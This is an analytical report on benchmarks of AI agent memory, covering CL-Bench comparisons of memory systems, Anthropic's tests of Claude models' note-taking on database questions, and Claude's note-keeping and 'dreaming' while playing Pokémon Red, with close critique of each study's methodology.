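| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | −7.6 | 3.6 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than using systems built to manage memory. The fairest comparison is between systems that use the same model. With GPT-5.4, full history beat the notepad and clearly beat ACE, which cost more than three times as much. Its advantage over Mem0 is less clear. Full history had the higher reward, but the two gains were practically equal in June, and Mem0's was higher in November. The margins of error in June were 9 points for full history and 6 for Mem0, so neither ranking is secure. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full history on both measures.

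The results provide little evidence about whether memory helps better models more. In both families where full history was tested with two models, the more expensive model gained less (Opus less than Sonnet, and Gemini Pro less than Gemini Flash). But Opus wasn't the stronger model on these tasks, since without memory it beat Sonnet only in codebase adaptation.

An unedited history might work so well because, unlike a set of notes, it keeps every detail that could matter later. Asawa also suspects that a model relies too heavily on notes it has already written and has more difficulty correcting them, though this is an untested intuition.

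A team at Meta repeated the comparison in October 2026 with newer models. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, report these normalised gains on CL-Bench:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACE | 4.2% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| Full history | 19.1% | 29.9% | 23.4% |
| ReHarness, the team's own system | 21.7% | 31.7% | 23.3% |

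Full history beat Mem0 and ACE with every model, which supports the original finding more strongly than the original data did. ReHarness was slightly ahead of full history with two of the three models. After each problem, it checks whether the notes it retrieved were helpful and rewrites them if they weren't. In the team's example, an agent sorts numbers in descending order and writes a note that larger numbers go first. When the next task asks for ascending order, the agent follows the note and makes a mistake, so ReHarness limits the note to descending lists.

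The advantage of full history didn't extend to the other two benchmarks in the same experiment. On MemoryBench, a set of long writing tasks, full history's gain averaged 2.5% across the three models, compared with 3.9% for Mem0. On MemoryArena, which includes shopping and travel planning, full history and Mem0 were almost equal. Full history may therefore be better suited to problems like those in CL-Bench, where an exact column name or an old sales figure can matter later, than to tasks in general.

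### Longer histories

CL-Bench's sequences range from 12 to 120 problems. Keeping the full history costs more as a sequence grows. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (Bajaj, 2026) tested this with 174 questions about a Formula 1 racing database, using two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One agent kept a single conversation, while the other started a new one for each question.

| | Correct answers (of 174) | Queries per question, last 40 questions | Total cost |
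|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, new conversations (3 runs) | 65–67 | 4.6–5.6 | about $4.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, full history | 74 | 0.95 | $9.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, new conversations | 63 | 3.85 | $3.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, full history | 87 | 1.08 | $11.10 |

With its history, Luna needed about a fifth as many queries by the end, but it answered only slightly more questions correctly and cost twice as much. Each model had only one run with full history, so the small difference in Luna's correct answers could be luck. A single score for gain would hide that queries and accuracy improved while cost got worse. Bajaj recommends reporting the three measures separately and measuring them late in the sequence, once the agent has finished exploring. Compaction kept the context to around 30,000 tokens instead of about 100,000, but raised the cost further, partly because writing summaries required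 extra calls.

Too much history can also make an agent worse. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) had agents fix up to 40 software issues from the same project in one session. With a context window of 200,000 tokens and automatic summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fixed almost as many as when they started each issue afresh. With a window of a million tokens, which let them keep most of the raw history, their success rates fell 7.1 and 4.3 percentage points below that baseline. CL-Bench's result may therefore hold only for short histories, as Asawa acknowledges by describing its sequences as medium-length.

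### Two ways to misuse experience

Asawa and colleagues also read the agents' transcripts to see why they didn't learn more, and describe two kinds of failure.

In sales prediction, one agent repeatedly let its latest result outweigh all its earlier evidence. After scoring 0.945 on a set of 75 forecasts, it decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted almost constant sales of about 230 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated the same product, and predicted that sales would rise from 321 to 580 over five years. It had enough evidence to settle on a forecast between the two.

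The other failure is having useful knowledge and not applying it. In cohort studies, the fifteenth dataset given to an agent with a notepad lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had to estimate those groups' survival from earlier studies, which had measured the variables. Instead, it dismissed the groups as "a different study schema" and submitted the same three survival rates for all 28. Its reward was 0.005, hardly better than if it had reported the average patient's survival rates for every group.

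These are individual examples, and Asawa and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred. They do separate each system's gain on the first problem after a change of conditions, when only older experience can help, from its gain on all other problems. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on those first problems, while Sonnet with the notepad gained the most. The sample is small, though, since in database exploration only question 21 can show whether older experience still helps after the migration.

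### Whether one task can help another

If an agent works through 50 tasks and its memory makes no difference, the memory system may be bad, or the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recent benchmarks can't distinguish these explanations because they rely on what it calls naive streams, sequences assembled with little analysis of how the tasks relate to one another.

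AgentCL, published in the same month as CL-Bench, compares naive streams of tasks with compositional ones, which are designed so that parts of earlier solutions can be reused. In a compositional stream, an agent might write a function that removes duplicate customers from a list, and later need that function for a report on new customers. In a naive stream, the report might follow a series of unrelated puzzles, so the agent's memory would contain mostly irrelevant material, which it may retrieve and apply by mistake. Comparing the two streams tests whether a memory system can use relevant experience and ignore the rest. Shu and colleagues also test agents on tasks held out of the stream, which cover coding, web research and language reasoning.

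The memory designs performed similarly on naive streams and differed more on compositional ones. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes lowered performance. For one set of held-out coding problems, the best accuracy Shu and colleagues list was 71.7% after a compositional stream and 70.8% after a naive one. Practice on related tasks seems to have helped little on other problems, although measuring this properly would require a stateless baseline.

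Specialists checked every sequence in CL-Bench for reusable knowledge, which avoids the problem of unrelated tasks but means the results can't show how much memory would help with ordinary work. Froger and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks designed to reward memory, and tested existing tasks instead. They used the software issues already mentioned and a set of errands for a personal assistant, such as searching emails and managing a calendar. Averaged over these tests, working in one continuous session changed the success rates of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by less than two percentage points and lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's by 5.9 points. But all three models wrote 20 to 60% fewer tokens, and they opened about a quarter to a third fewer files when fixing software. As with Bajaj's agents, experience mostly saved effort. CL-Bench's rewards for database and software tasks combine correctness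 with efficiency, so an agent can earn a substantially higher reward without solving any more problems.

Even when tasks are related, their order matters. *LifeMem* (2026) tested one memory system on the same tasks in two orders. With similar tasks grouped together, the system scored 44.1 using GPT-4o mini and 48.0 using DeepSeek V3.2. In random order, the scores fell to 39.6 and 44.3. When the system waited until it had five new experiences of the same type and then saved them together, it recovered about half of the loss with one model and two thirds with the other.

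CL-Bench partly controls for this by shuffling the problems between runs wherever the task allows, but only within each stage. All nine bug reports from one Python project still come before the ten from the other, which probably favours memory. A developer who switches between projects every hour would give the agent a harder test. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer to this by combining the six CL-Bench tasks with 97 requests from bank customers into one varied stream.

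### What else can produce a gain

An agent with a history reads far more text than its stateless baseline. CL-Bench gives both the same limits on queries and steps, but not on tokens, and its published costs don't include the baseline's.

*VibeMemBench* (2026), a test for programming agents, includes a control for the effect of adding any text at all. In one condition, the harness inserts a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software in place of the memories. If the agent improves with real memories but not with this passage, the improvement must come from what the memories contain.

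That control would not detect an agent that had only learned the answer format. Every CL-Bench task requires a structured answer, and an agent that can see its earlier attempts also sees which ones the scoring software accepted. Spectrum monitoring seems safe from this problem. All 12 systems had almost exactly the same stateless score, 19.76 out of 90, which suggests that they could all fill in the report correctly and differed only in what they remembered. Database exploration is less clear, because its baselines contain many zeros and the published totals don't separate misunderstood tables from other mistakes. One solution would be to give the baseline agent a history from a different database, which would teach it the format and a sensible way of working but nothing about the tables being tested.

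The reference ceilings are another reason to interpret the percentages carefully. The spectrum monitoring task scores the agent's report against all 13 channels from the first scan, but the eight or so narrower ones are almost silent for the first 30 scans, so no agent could earn the maximum. A normalised gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that an agent learned a quarter of what was possible.

Finally, the published margins of error understate the effect of chance on the baselines. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with its experience but only once without it, and the margins reflect only the five runs. In cohort studies, for example, GPT-5.4 with the notepad scored 0.48 with its notes and 1.38 without them, which is higher than any of the 12 systems scored with experience. The baselines for the other four systems that used GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.38 to 0.99. If the notepad's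 baseline had equalled the average of all five, its overall gain in June would have been about 13% instead of 8%. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory on the histories of real software projects, reduces this risk by running the baseline three more times and examining the 68 tasks that it failed every time, because a success with memory on those tasks is much less likely to be luck.

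## Successive Claude models answering database questions with and without notes

The original CL-Bench results did not show whether memory helps better models more. Anthropic got closer to an answer in November 2026 by running several generations of Claude on CL-Bench's database task with and without notes, then reading the notes each model had written.

### A new session for every question

After answering each question about the database, the agent receives the correct answer and can write a note for later questions. Every question starts a new session in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted harness, and only a directory of memory files carries over, 机器之心 reports.

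These conditions are stricter than keeping the full history, which did best in the original benchmark, because Claude no longer has any detail it didn't write down when the next question comes.

But the feedback makes the test easier than most real work. An agent that reads the wrong price column may never notice unless someone tells it the right answer, which lets it look for the cause. An assistant to a business analyst seldom gets this kind of help, so it would probably learn more slowly.

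### A smaller gain for the newer models

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* gives the average rewards for three of the models. The last two columns are calculated from these averages, taking 1 as the highest possible reward.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Memory gain | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 59% |
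| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

Memory helped all three models a lot, and it helped Opus 5 the most on all three measures. Opus 5 gained the most reward, the largest share of its headroom, and the most relative to its starting score (45%, compared with 28% for Opus 5.5 and 29% for Sonnet 5.5). In the Slay the Spire experiments, by contrast, which model benefited more depended on the measure.

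Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as "a major step up from Opus 5", so Opus 5 isn't the most capable of the three models. Opus 5.5 leads Opus 5 by 0.09 without notes but only by about 0.02 with them. The interaction between model and notes is therefore negative, at about −0.07.

The table overstates the models' headroom. Under CL-Bench's scoring rule, a correct answer after one query earns 14/15, or 0.933, and an agent can rarely answer a new question without a query. If 0.933 is the practical maximum, Opus 5 gained 69% of its headroom, Opus 5.5 gained 66% and Sonnet 5.5 gained 65%. The order stays the same, but the models are only a few points apart. Opus 5.5 with notes is already within 0.1 of that maximum, so a better note-taker could score only slightly higher.

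Chance could account for the rest of the difference. If Anthropic had run all 40 questions once in each condition, the difference between two models' gains would have a standard error of roughly 0.1, larger than the difference itself. Repeated runs would reduce that error, as would the fact that all the models answered the same questions. The individual gains of 0.18 to 0.26 are much less likely to be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the gain stopped growing between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 rather than shrank.

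Averages over the whole sequence also understate how much the notes help by the end, because the directory is empty at the first question and nearly empty for the next few. Anthropic charts reward over the sequence, but as a cumulative average, which reacts slowly to change. An agent that averaged 0.90 on the first 20 questions and 0.60 on the five after the database changed would have a cumulative average of 0.84. The average reward for each block of five questions would show much more clearly whether the agent had noticed that its notes were out of date.

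### Why a better model can need its notes less

Suppose a model has to find the average price of a pair of headphones in a database that stores electronics prices in cents. An older model without notes doesn't check the unit, so it reports a price a hundred times too high and scores zero. With a note about the unit, it gets the answer in one query and scores 0.93, so the note raises its score by 0.93.

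Without notes, a newer model runs two more queries to check a suspicious price of several thousand dollars, answers correctly, and scores 0.80. With the same note, it doesn't need those two queries, but its score rises by only 0.13. The note is as accurate and relevant as before, but the newer model can do more of the work without it.

The average reward doesn't show accuracy and the number of queries separately. A reward of 0.655 could mean that Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly after about five queries, or that it answered three quarters of them correctly after about two. In the first case, notes would save effort, as they did for Bajaj's agents. In the second, they would also have to prevent wrong answers, their main effect for Sonnet 4.6 in the original benchmark. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by reporting both the share of correct answers and the number of queries.

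Greater capability therefore affects the memory gain in two opposite ways. A better model writes more useful notes and is more likely to consult them, which increases the gain. It also makes fewer of the mistakes that notes could prevent, which reduces the gain. On the same test, the gain could easily rise over several generations of models and then fall once the score without notes gets close enough to the maximum.

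This result is compatible with Anthropic's claim that memory helped Fable 5 three times more than Opus 4.8 in Slay the Spire, because a long game that even good players often lose may leave much more room for improvement than 40 database questions. But the result does rule out a general law that more capable models gain more from memory, so a company can't predict how much memory will help its next model by extrapolating from the last two.

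Lance Martin, who works at Anthropic, reported in a talk that performance on the same database task improved across the models he tested. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, attributes this to distillation, by which he means choosing a general lesson that will help in a future session over a fact useful only in the current one. This is plausible for the earlier generations, whose notes did become more general. But better scores with notes aren't enough to establish it, since scores without notes can rise at the same time. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the score without notes rose by far more than the score with them.

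### From guesses to verified rules

A wrong answer is useful to a later session only if the agent works out what went wrong. In Anthropic's account, the full process is to record the failure, propose a cause, test it, and turn the result into a rule for future questions. The models differed in how many of these four stages they completed.

Sonnet 4.6 proposed causes but never tested them, and left scattered files with a few guesses in each. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough*, a summary of an article by Martin, quotes one such note, "maybe prc instead of prc_usd?" The next session still has to find out which column is right, and a careless reader might mistake the guess for an answer.

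Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began marking facts as checked or unchecked. Sonnet 5 used the feedback more directly, labelling answers the grader accepted as confirmed and writing corrections for those it rejected. Opus 5 was the first model to complete all four stages. Most of its entries contained a rule and the evidence for it, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls it had come across. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also wrote verified rules.

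Notes that include their evidence are especially helpful in this task, because the database changes halfway through. For example, if a note records that prices are in column prc and includes the query that confirmed this, the agent can rerun the query to check whether it is still true. Without the query, the agent has to trust the note or work out the column again.

Design Hub also reports how much the models verified in an earlier run. Opus 4.7 checked between 7% and 33% of what it could have checked, with a median of about 17%, while Fable 5 checked as much as 73% (22 of 30). The 73% is Fable 5's best result, so it should be compared with Opus 4.7's best, 33%. It also isn't clear what counted as a check. Fable 5's higher rate is consistent with Anthropic's later description of the notes.

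None of this proves that better notes caused the higher scores. A model that tests its guesses about a column is probably also more careful when it writes queries, and would score higher even with an empty directory. The three models that completed the whole process also had nearly equal scores with memory, which fits the idea that good notes matter but leaves too little variation to test it. Changing only how one model uses its notes gives better evidence.

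### One extra sentence for Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic did this by varying the instructions. In the basic version, it told Claude only that a memory folder was available. That was enough for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to improve substantially over their baselines.

Without a reminder, Sonnet 4.6 read its own notes less than half the time before answering, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. Failing to read its notes could by itself have eliminated more than half of Sonnet 4.6's potential gain.

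Anthropic then added a sentence telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its memory files before answering and to verify its guesses explicitly. 机器之心 reports that the model's score nearly doubled, and Lorica gives the figures as 0.364 before and 0.641 after. The increase of 0.277 is larger than Opus 5's entire gain from memory. The weights were the same in both runs, so Sonnet 4.6 could already take useful notes but did not do so by default.

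Elicitation affected this memory result. The low score came from poor use of the memory tool, but a reader who saw only that score might have concluded that Sonnet 4.6 could not learn from its experience.

The test doesn't show which half of the sentence helped, the advice to read the notes more often or the advice to test guesses. Reading the notes more often would help even if they stayed the same, while testing guesses would improve the notes themselves. Running the test with each half alone would show how much each contributes. The stateless baseline should get the sentence too, since advice to test guesses could raise the score without any memory.

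Anthropic apparently wrote the sentence with Sonnet 4.6's failures on this task in mind. Its advice might help less on a new task, where the agent's main problem could be something else, such as badly named files.

### When a rule removes most of the gain

More detailed instructions can also do harm. Anthropic tested several specific rules, one at a time, and measured the gain from memory with and without each. When told to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both lost most of that gain.

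Under this rule, the agent can record what it learns from wrong answers but not useful information it finds while answering correctly. If Claude needs six queries to find the table of verified purchases and then answers correctly, it can't save the table's location, even though a later session will need it. The loss grows as the model improves, because an agent that answers 30 of the 40 questions correctly could write about only ten of them.

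Martin describes a similar problem with memory systems that fix in advance the types of memory an agent must save. In his experience, overly prescriptive schemes made performance worse, whether the agent stored its notes in files or in a database. Anthropic now simply tells its frontier models to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth remembering, and leaves the rest to them.

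The evidence for this policy is weaker than it may seem. Sonnet 4.6 improved when told to do more with its notes, while the two Opus models did worse when told to save less, so the difference between the instructions could matter more than the difference between the models. Anthropic would have to test every model with both instructions to separate the two effects. If "record only failures" also hurt Sonnet 4.6, it would be a bad rule for all three models.

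Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that recent models can still need specific instructions. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) discusses three agent harnesses running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Continual-ARC, a test in which puzzles come back later with different inputs. With default settings, the harnesses' memories achieved almost none of the savings in effort that experience made possible. When told to keep one working program for each puzzle, the harnesses achieved 17% to 62% of those savings. That instruction is narrow, but unlike "record only failures", it specifies what a later attempt will need.

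### Comparing models under one fixed prompt

Giving every model the same prompt can still favour one of them, although experimenters normally do it to avoid the appearance of favouritism. With memory and general instructions, Opus 5 scored about 0.46 higher than Sonnet 4.6. Adding the extra sentence for Sonnet 4.6 reduced the gap to about 0.18, so wording accounts for some 60% of what a reader might have taken for a difference in ability.

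The effect on the interaction is more serious, because the extra sentence can change which model gains more from memory. If Sonnet 4.6 scores b without memory, and the extra sentence doesn't change b, its gain from memory is 0.364 − b with the general instructions and 0.641 − b with the extra sentence. Opus 5 gains about 0.26. So for any b between roughly 0.11 and 0.37, Opus 5 gains more under the general instructions, but Sonnet 4.6 gains more once it has the extra sentence.

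That range covers most of the plausible values. Asawa and colleagues measured a baseline of 0.16 for Sonnet 4.6, although in a different harness. If b were 0.16 here too, the interaction would change from about 0.05 in favour of Opus 5 to more than 0.2 in favour of Sonnet 4.6. As a share of headroom, the two models would be almost level, at 57% for Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for Opus 5. A single sentence in the prompt would determine whether an experimenter reported that memory helps the stronger model more, the weaker model more, or both about equally.

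The same sentence complicates the earlier finding that a full history works better than notes. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.38 with its full history in the original benchmark, almost the same as the 0.364 it scored with notes and general instructions in Anthropic's harness. Adding the sentence raised its score with notes to 0.641. The two harnesses differ too much for this to prove that notes are better, but it suggests that some memory systems in CL-Bench did worse than the full history because nobody had told the model how to use them well.

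The right prompt depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that plans to replace one model with another and change nothing else should test both with the prompt it already uses. Lorica recommends revisiting the memory instructions whenever the model changes, and a company that does so needs to know how each model performs after some tuning. The tuned score is also more informative for research on what models can achieve. To keep the comparison fair, experimenters could allow each model the same number of attempts at improving its prompt, tune on a separate database, and publish results for both the common prompt and the tuned ones.

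### A developer testing its own models

Anthropic built the models, ran the harness and chose the instructions. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells memory as a feature of Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that its latest models are "more discerning about what to remember". However, Opus 5.5 gains less from its memory than Opus 5 does, so Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen these results to show that each new model makes better use of memory.

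The choice of task and harness probably matters more than any deliberate bias. The database questions are only one of CL-Bench's six tasks, and Sonnet 4.6's gains in the original results varied widely from task to task. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to work with a directory of files like the one in the test. If so, some of their skill at taking notes would be familiarity with this format, and they might do worse with another company's memory system.

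The baselines may also have risen because the training data for Opus 5.5 included material about CL-Bench. The benchmark's code has been public since June 2026, Opus 5 came out on July 24 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. If Opus 5.5 was trained on such material, it might already have known some of the column names and traps, which would raise its stateless score and reduce its memory gain, as in the table. There is no evidence that this happened, and ordinary progress at writing database queries would explain the pattern just as well. Anthropic could find out by repeating the test on a new database with different names and traps.

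## Note-taking in Pokémon

In the database test, the agent learned the right answer after every question, and the facts it had recorded changed only once. In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, nothing corrects a player's notes, and the game's state changes with almost every move. The player explores a region called Kanto, catches and trains creatures, and has to beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge, before a final series of battles. An AI agent needs tens of thousands of steps to finish, each one a round of looking at the screen and deciding what to do. A context window can't hold that much history, so the agent has to rely on notes or summaries.

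### Two memory folders after 10,000 steps

Anthropic gave several Claude models a folder they could read from and write to while playing Pokémon. It then compared the folders that Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) had after about 10,000 steps. The text lengths below come from InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), and the other figures come from 机器之心.

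| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files | 413 | 9, plus a top-level summary |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Total text (characters) | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 created a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. Its folder contained about 245,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, which was too many to fit in its 200,000-token context window. Fable 5's whole folder was about 11,000 tokens, so it could have reread everything at any time.

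Most of what Sonnet 3.7 wrote was true at first, but a note that the player has three potions becomes false when the player drinks one, and nothing in the file shows the change. Suppose each note about the state of the game has a 10% chance of becoming false in any 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, only 35% of those notes would still be true, and the agent would have to check them all to find out which. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which an agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

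Maintaining the notes also took more and more of Sonnet 3.7's time. Around step 10,000, it started building its fourth set of "main" memory folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine, and did nothing in the game.

Fable 5 recorded only what the game wouldn't show it again, so it left out the player's money and position, which are available on every turn. Its top-level file held the current goal, a plan for the next gym and its own rules for using the memory. One folder contained directions for different routes, and the other contained advice about how the game works. Directions and game rules rarely change, and the notes are the only record of the plan.

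A short note can still be wrong. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. An ordinary ball catches a healthy Magikarp about a third of the time, so about 6% of players would fail seven times in a row. The eighth ball had a fair chance of working anyway. The game's random numbers depend partly on timing, so the rule isn't absurd, but one success isn't enough to confirm it.

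The number of files isn't a reliable sign of good notes either. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) recounts an earlier comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files, one of which contained lessons from its own failures. But Sonnet 3.5 also wrote far less than Sonnet 3.7 and did worse. The better players all recorded plans and general lessons. Claude Opus 5.5 later finished the game with a small set of notes on its current goal and next steps, which it revised as it played.

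### The wrong note at Mount Moon

One mistake about a building shows how a note can mislead an agent for thousands of moves. Mount Moon is a cave system between Pewter City and Cerulean City, with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as a landmark.

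According to 机器之心, Claude at some point wrongly noted that the Pokémon Center was on the eastern side of the mountain. When it next left the building, it concluded that Mount Moon was behind it and recorded the cave as finished. A few steps later it fell off the ledge and landed on the earlier road. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had walked too far west. It still believed it had already crossed the mountain.

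The note was hard to correct during play because it shaped how Claude interpreted new evidence. Landing on an old road should have made Claude doubt the landmark, but Claude found an explanation that let it keep believing in the landmark. The incomplete navigation tool made this easier. A better map might have prevented the episode without any change to the memory system.

Anthropic then tried "dreaming", in which Claude revises its notes between sessions. This is similar to "sleep-time compute", which researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed as a way for models to reorganise information between interactions. Claude compared the folder with the transcripts of earlier sessions, found the error and rewrote the notes. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mount Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

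In the run that kept the wrong note, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it said it should stop instead of going in circles, but it received an automatic reply to continue. Claude went back to Pewter City to heal and buy supplies, and never reached Cerulean City.

The correction worked because the transcripts contained better evidence than the notes. Dreaming can't fix a mistake that appears in both. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a door for a conveyor belt while playing the game, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026). If a transcript contains only that description, a model rereading it may confirm the error. Keeping the original screenshots would give the model more reliable evidence to check.

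A simpler safeguard is to instruct the agent to treat its notes as past guesses and test any claim that the game is stuck. Hu added this instruction after an early experiment in which a small model wrote that all movement directions failed, then relied on that note instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. The instruction helps when the current screen can show whether a note is correct. At Mount Moon, the earlier transcripts were more useful because the agent needed to know where it had already been.

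### Branching from a saved game

An emulator, software that imitates the original console, lets an experimenter test the effect of a note much more precisely than by comparing two complete playthroughs. The experimenter can save the exact state of the game, duplicate the save and the memory folder, correct the note in one folder, and let the same model continue from both. The two agents start with the same team, money, health and position, so none of these can explain a later difference. Anthropic's two runs come close to this design if they started from the same save.

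They would still test a whole dreaming pass rather than one corrected sentence. Claude may also have deleted other misleading notes or made the folder easier to read. To isolate the effect of the note about the Pokémon Center, the experimenter would have to change the Center's location in that note by hand and nothing else. A third branch, where a model tidies the folder but keeps the wrong location, would show how much the tidying contributed.

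One run per branch also can't separate the effect of the correction from luck. The model may choose differently when given the same screen twice, and a random battle can change what happens next. The three falls in the uncorrected run are good evidence about the mechanism, but they aren't independent trials, because the same folder and history led to all of them. With one success in one branch and one failure in the other, Fisher's exact test gives p = 1. If four corrected runs all got through and four uncorrected runs all failed, p would be about 0.03, so four runs per branch is the smallest number that could reach the usual 5% threshold.

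Such an experiment would be affordable. *Research Notes* (2025), which describes tests with Claude 3.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, puts the cost of 50,000 steps at about $1,500, or three cents per step. Claude Opus 4.5 crossed Mount Moon in about 1,000 steps on a public livestream. At that price and speed, eight branches would cost about $240. The total could be higher, because agents with the wrong note might have to run longer before the experimenter could count them as failures.

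Even eight clear results would concern only one error, which Anthropic already knew about. Experimenters couldn't use them to estimate how often Claude's notes contain serious mistakes, or how often dreaming replaces a correct note with a wrong one. For that, they would need to pick saved games at random, run a dreaming pass on each folder, and count both new errors and corrections.

Anthropic has run larger tests of dreaming, but they measure how well it organises documents. In one, agents running Claude Opus 5 built a set of linked pages from about 350,000 files belonging to Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Claude then answered 25 questions using only those pages, and the share of grading criteria it met rose from 13% to 48% as the number of dreaming sessions rose from 2 to 128. It met 53% with search alone and 61% with both search and the pages. In another task,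 Claude produced pages 1.77 times as long as the original documents, a mistake much like Sonnet 3.7's in Pokémon.

Kumar reports that strong models did no better with dreaming than with access to the raw logs. A strong agent at Mount Moon might have found its error by searching its transcripts, but it would first have had to suspect that its note was wrong. A scheduled dreaming pass runs whether or not the agent suspects a mistake.

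### Why badges don't measure memory alone

Fable 5 earned four badges and Sonnet 3.7 earned one, but the models differ in much more than their notes, so the difference doesn't show how much taking better notes helps. Anthropic's comparison also lacks the stateless baseline that the database experiment had, so we can't calculate how much memory helped either model.

Vision is one major difference. On the livestream, Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office building where the player needs a key card lying on the floor, then spent just over 50,000 steps inside. It often failed to see the card and dismissed it when it did. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months because it had trouble recognising the switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 could see the switches and finished the game in May 2026.

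Vision and memory also affect each other. A viewer who commented on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. It would have needed the note less if it could see better, and a better memory system would have helped it compensate for poor vision. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had trouble with many puzzles but kept good directions. When it needed an item it had left behind much earlier, it used its notes to get back to the right place quickly.

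The models also know the game from their training data, which includes many walkthroughs. The first Gemini agent got further than an early Claude agent because it remembered that the way out of Cerulean City was past a tree on the east side that the player can cut down. In Hu's experiment, 141 turns before Fable 5 received a parcel, it wrote about collecting it, despite instructions not to rely on its knowledge of Pokémon. A memory folder can therefore contain information that the agent never learned by playing. If Fable 5 writes down where the next town is, an experimenter has to check the transcript to see whether it saw the town or remembered it from a guide.

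Progress in badges is uneven too. A good player can collect several quickly and then spend weeks in one building, so two models may look far apart at step 10,000 and equal at step 60,000. Planning and luck also affect progress. Earlier Claude agents often used a move called Dig to escape from caves, which reset the puzzles inside. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches this move, so it couldn't make the same mistake.

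### Different harnesses in the public runs

Comparisons between companies' models had an even larger problem in 2025, because the Claude and Gemini agents received different kinds of help. Anthropic's livestream, Claude Plays Pokémon, began in February of that year, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical version of the game, in May. Given the difference in help, this was not the clear win for Gemini that it appeared to be.

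| Model and game | Progress | Help from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red, 2025 | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions | Game state as text, a navigation tool, a knowledge base and a second Claude that reviewed it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, 2025 | Finished | A small map, data on which squares the player could walk on, and specialised agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles |
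| Claude Opus 4.7, Red, 2026 | Finished | Highlighted walkable squares, notes, a zoom tool and saved screenshots |

Each tool can replace an ability that the experiment is supposed to measure. An agent that gets its coordinates as text doesn't have to work out its position from the picture. A route-finding program does part of the planning, and a map stores places that the agent would otherwise have to remember. Gemini's victory was therefore the result of both the model and its harness. By early 2026, a Gemini agent had finished the game with a harness comparable to Claude's, so later versions didn't need the elaborate tools.

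The harness changed between Claude models as well. *Claude Plays Pokemon* (2025) describes an early prompt that was mostly advice about tools and reminders to use the knowledge base instead of the model's own knowledge. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee behind the stream, later removed the reviewing model and some visual hints. For Opus 4.7 he added the zoom tool and the saved screenshots, and the agent could press more buttons in a single step. Opus 4.7 may have needed fewer steps than Opus 4.6 partly because each step did more. Some viewers suspect that it pressed more buttons in total. Running the older models in the newer harness would settle this, but nobody has published such a run.

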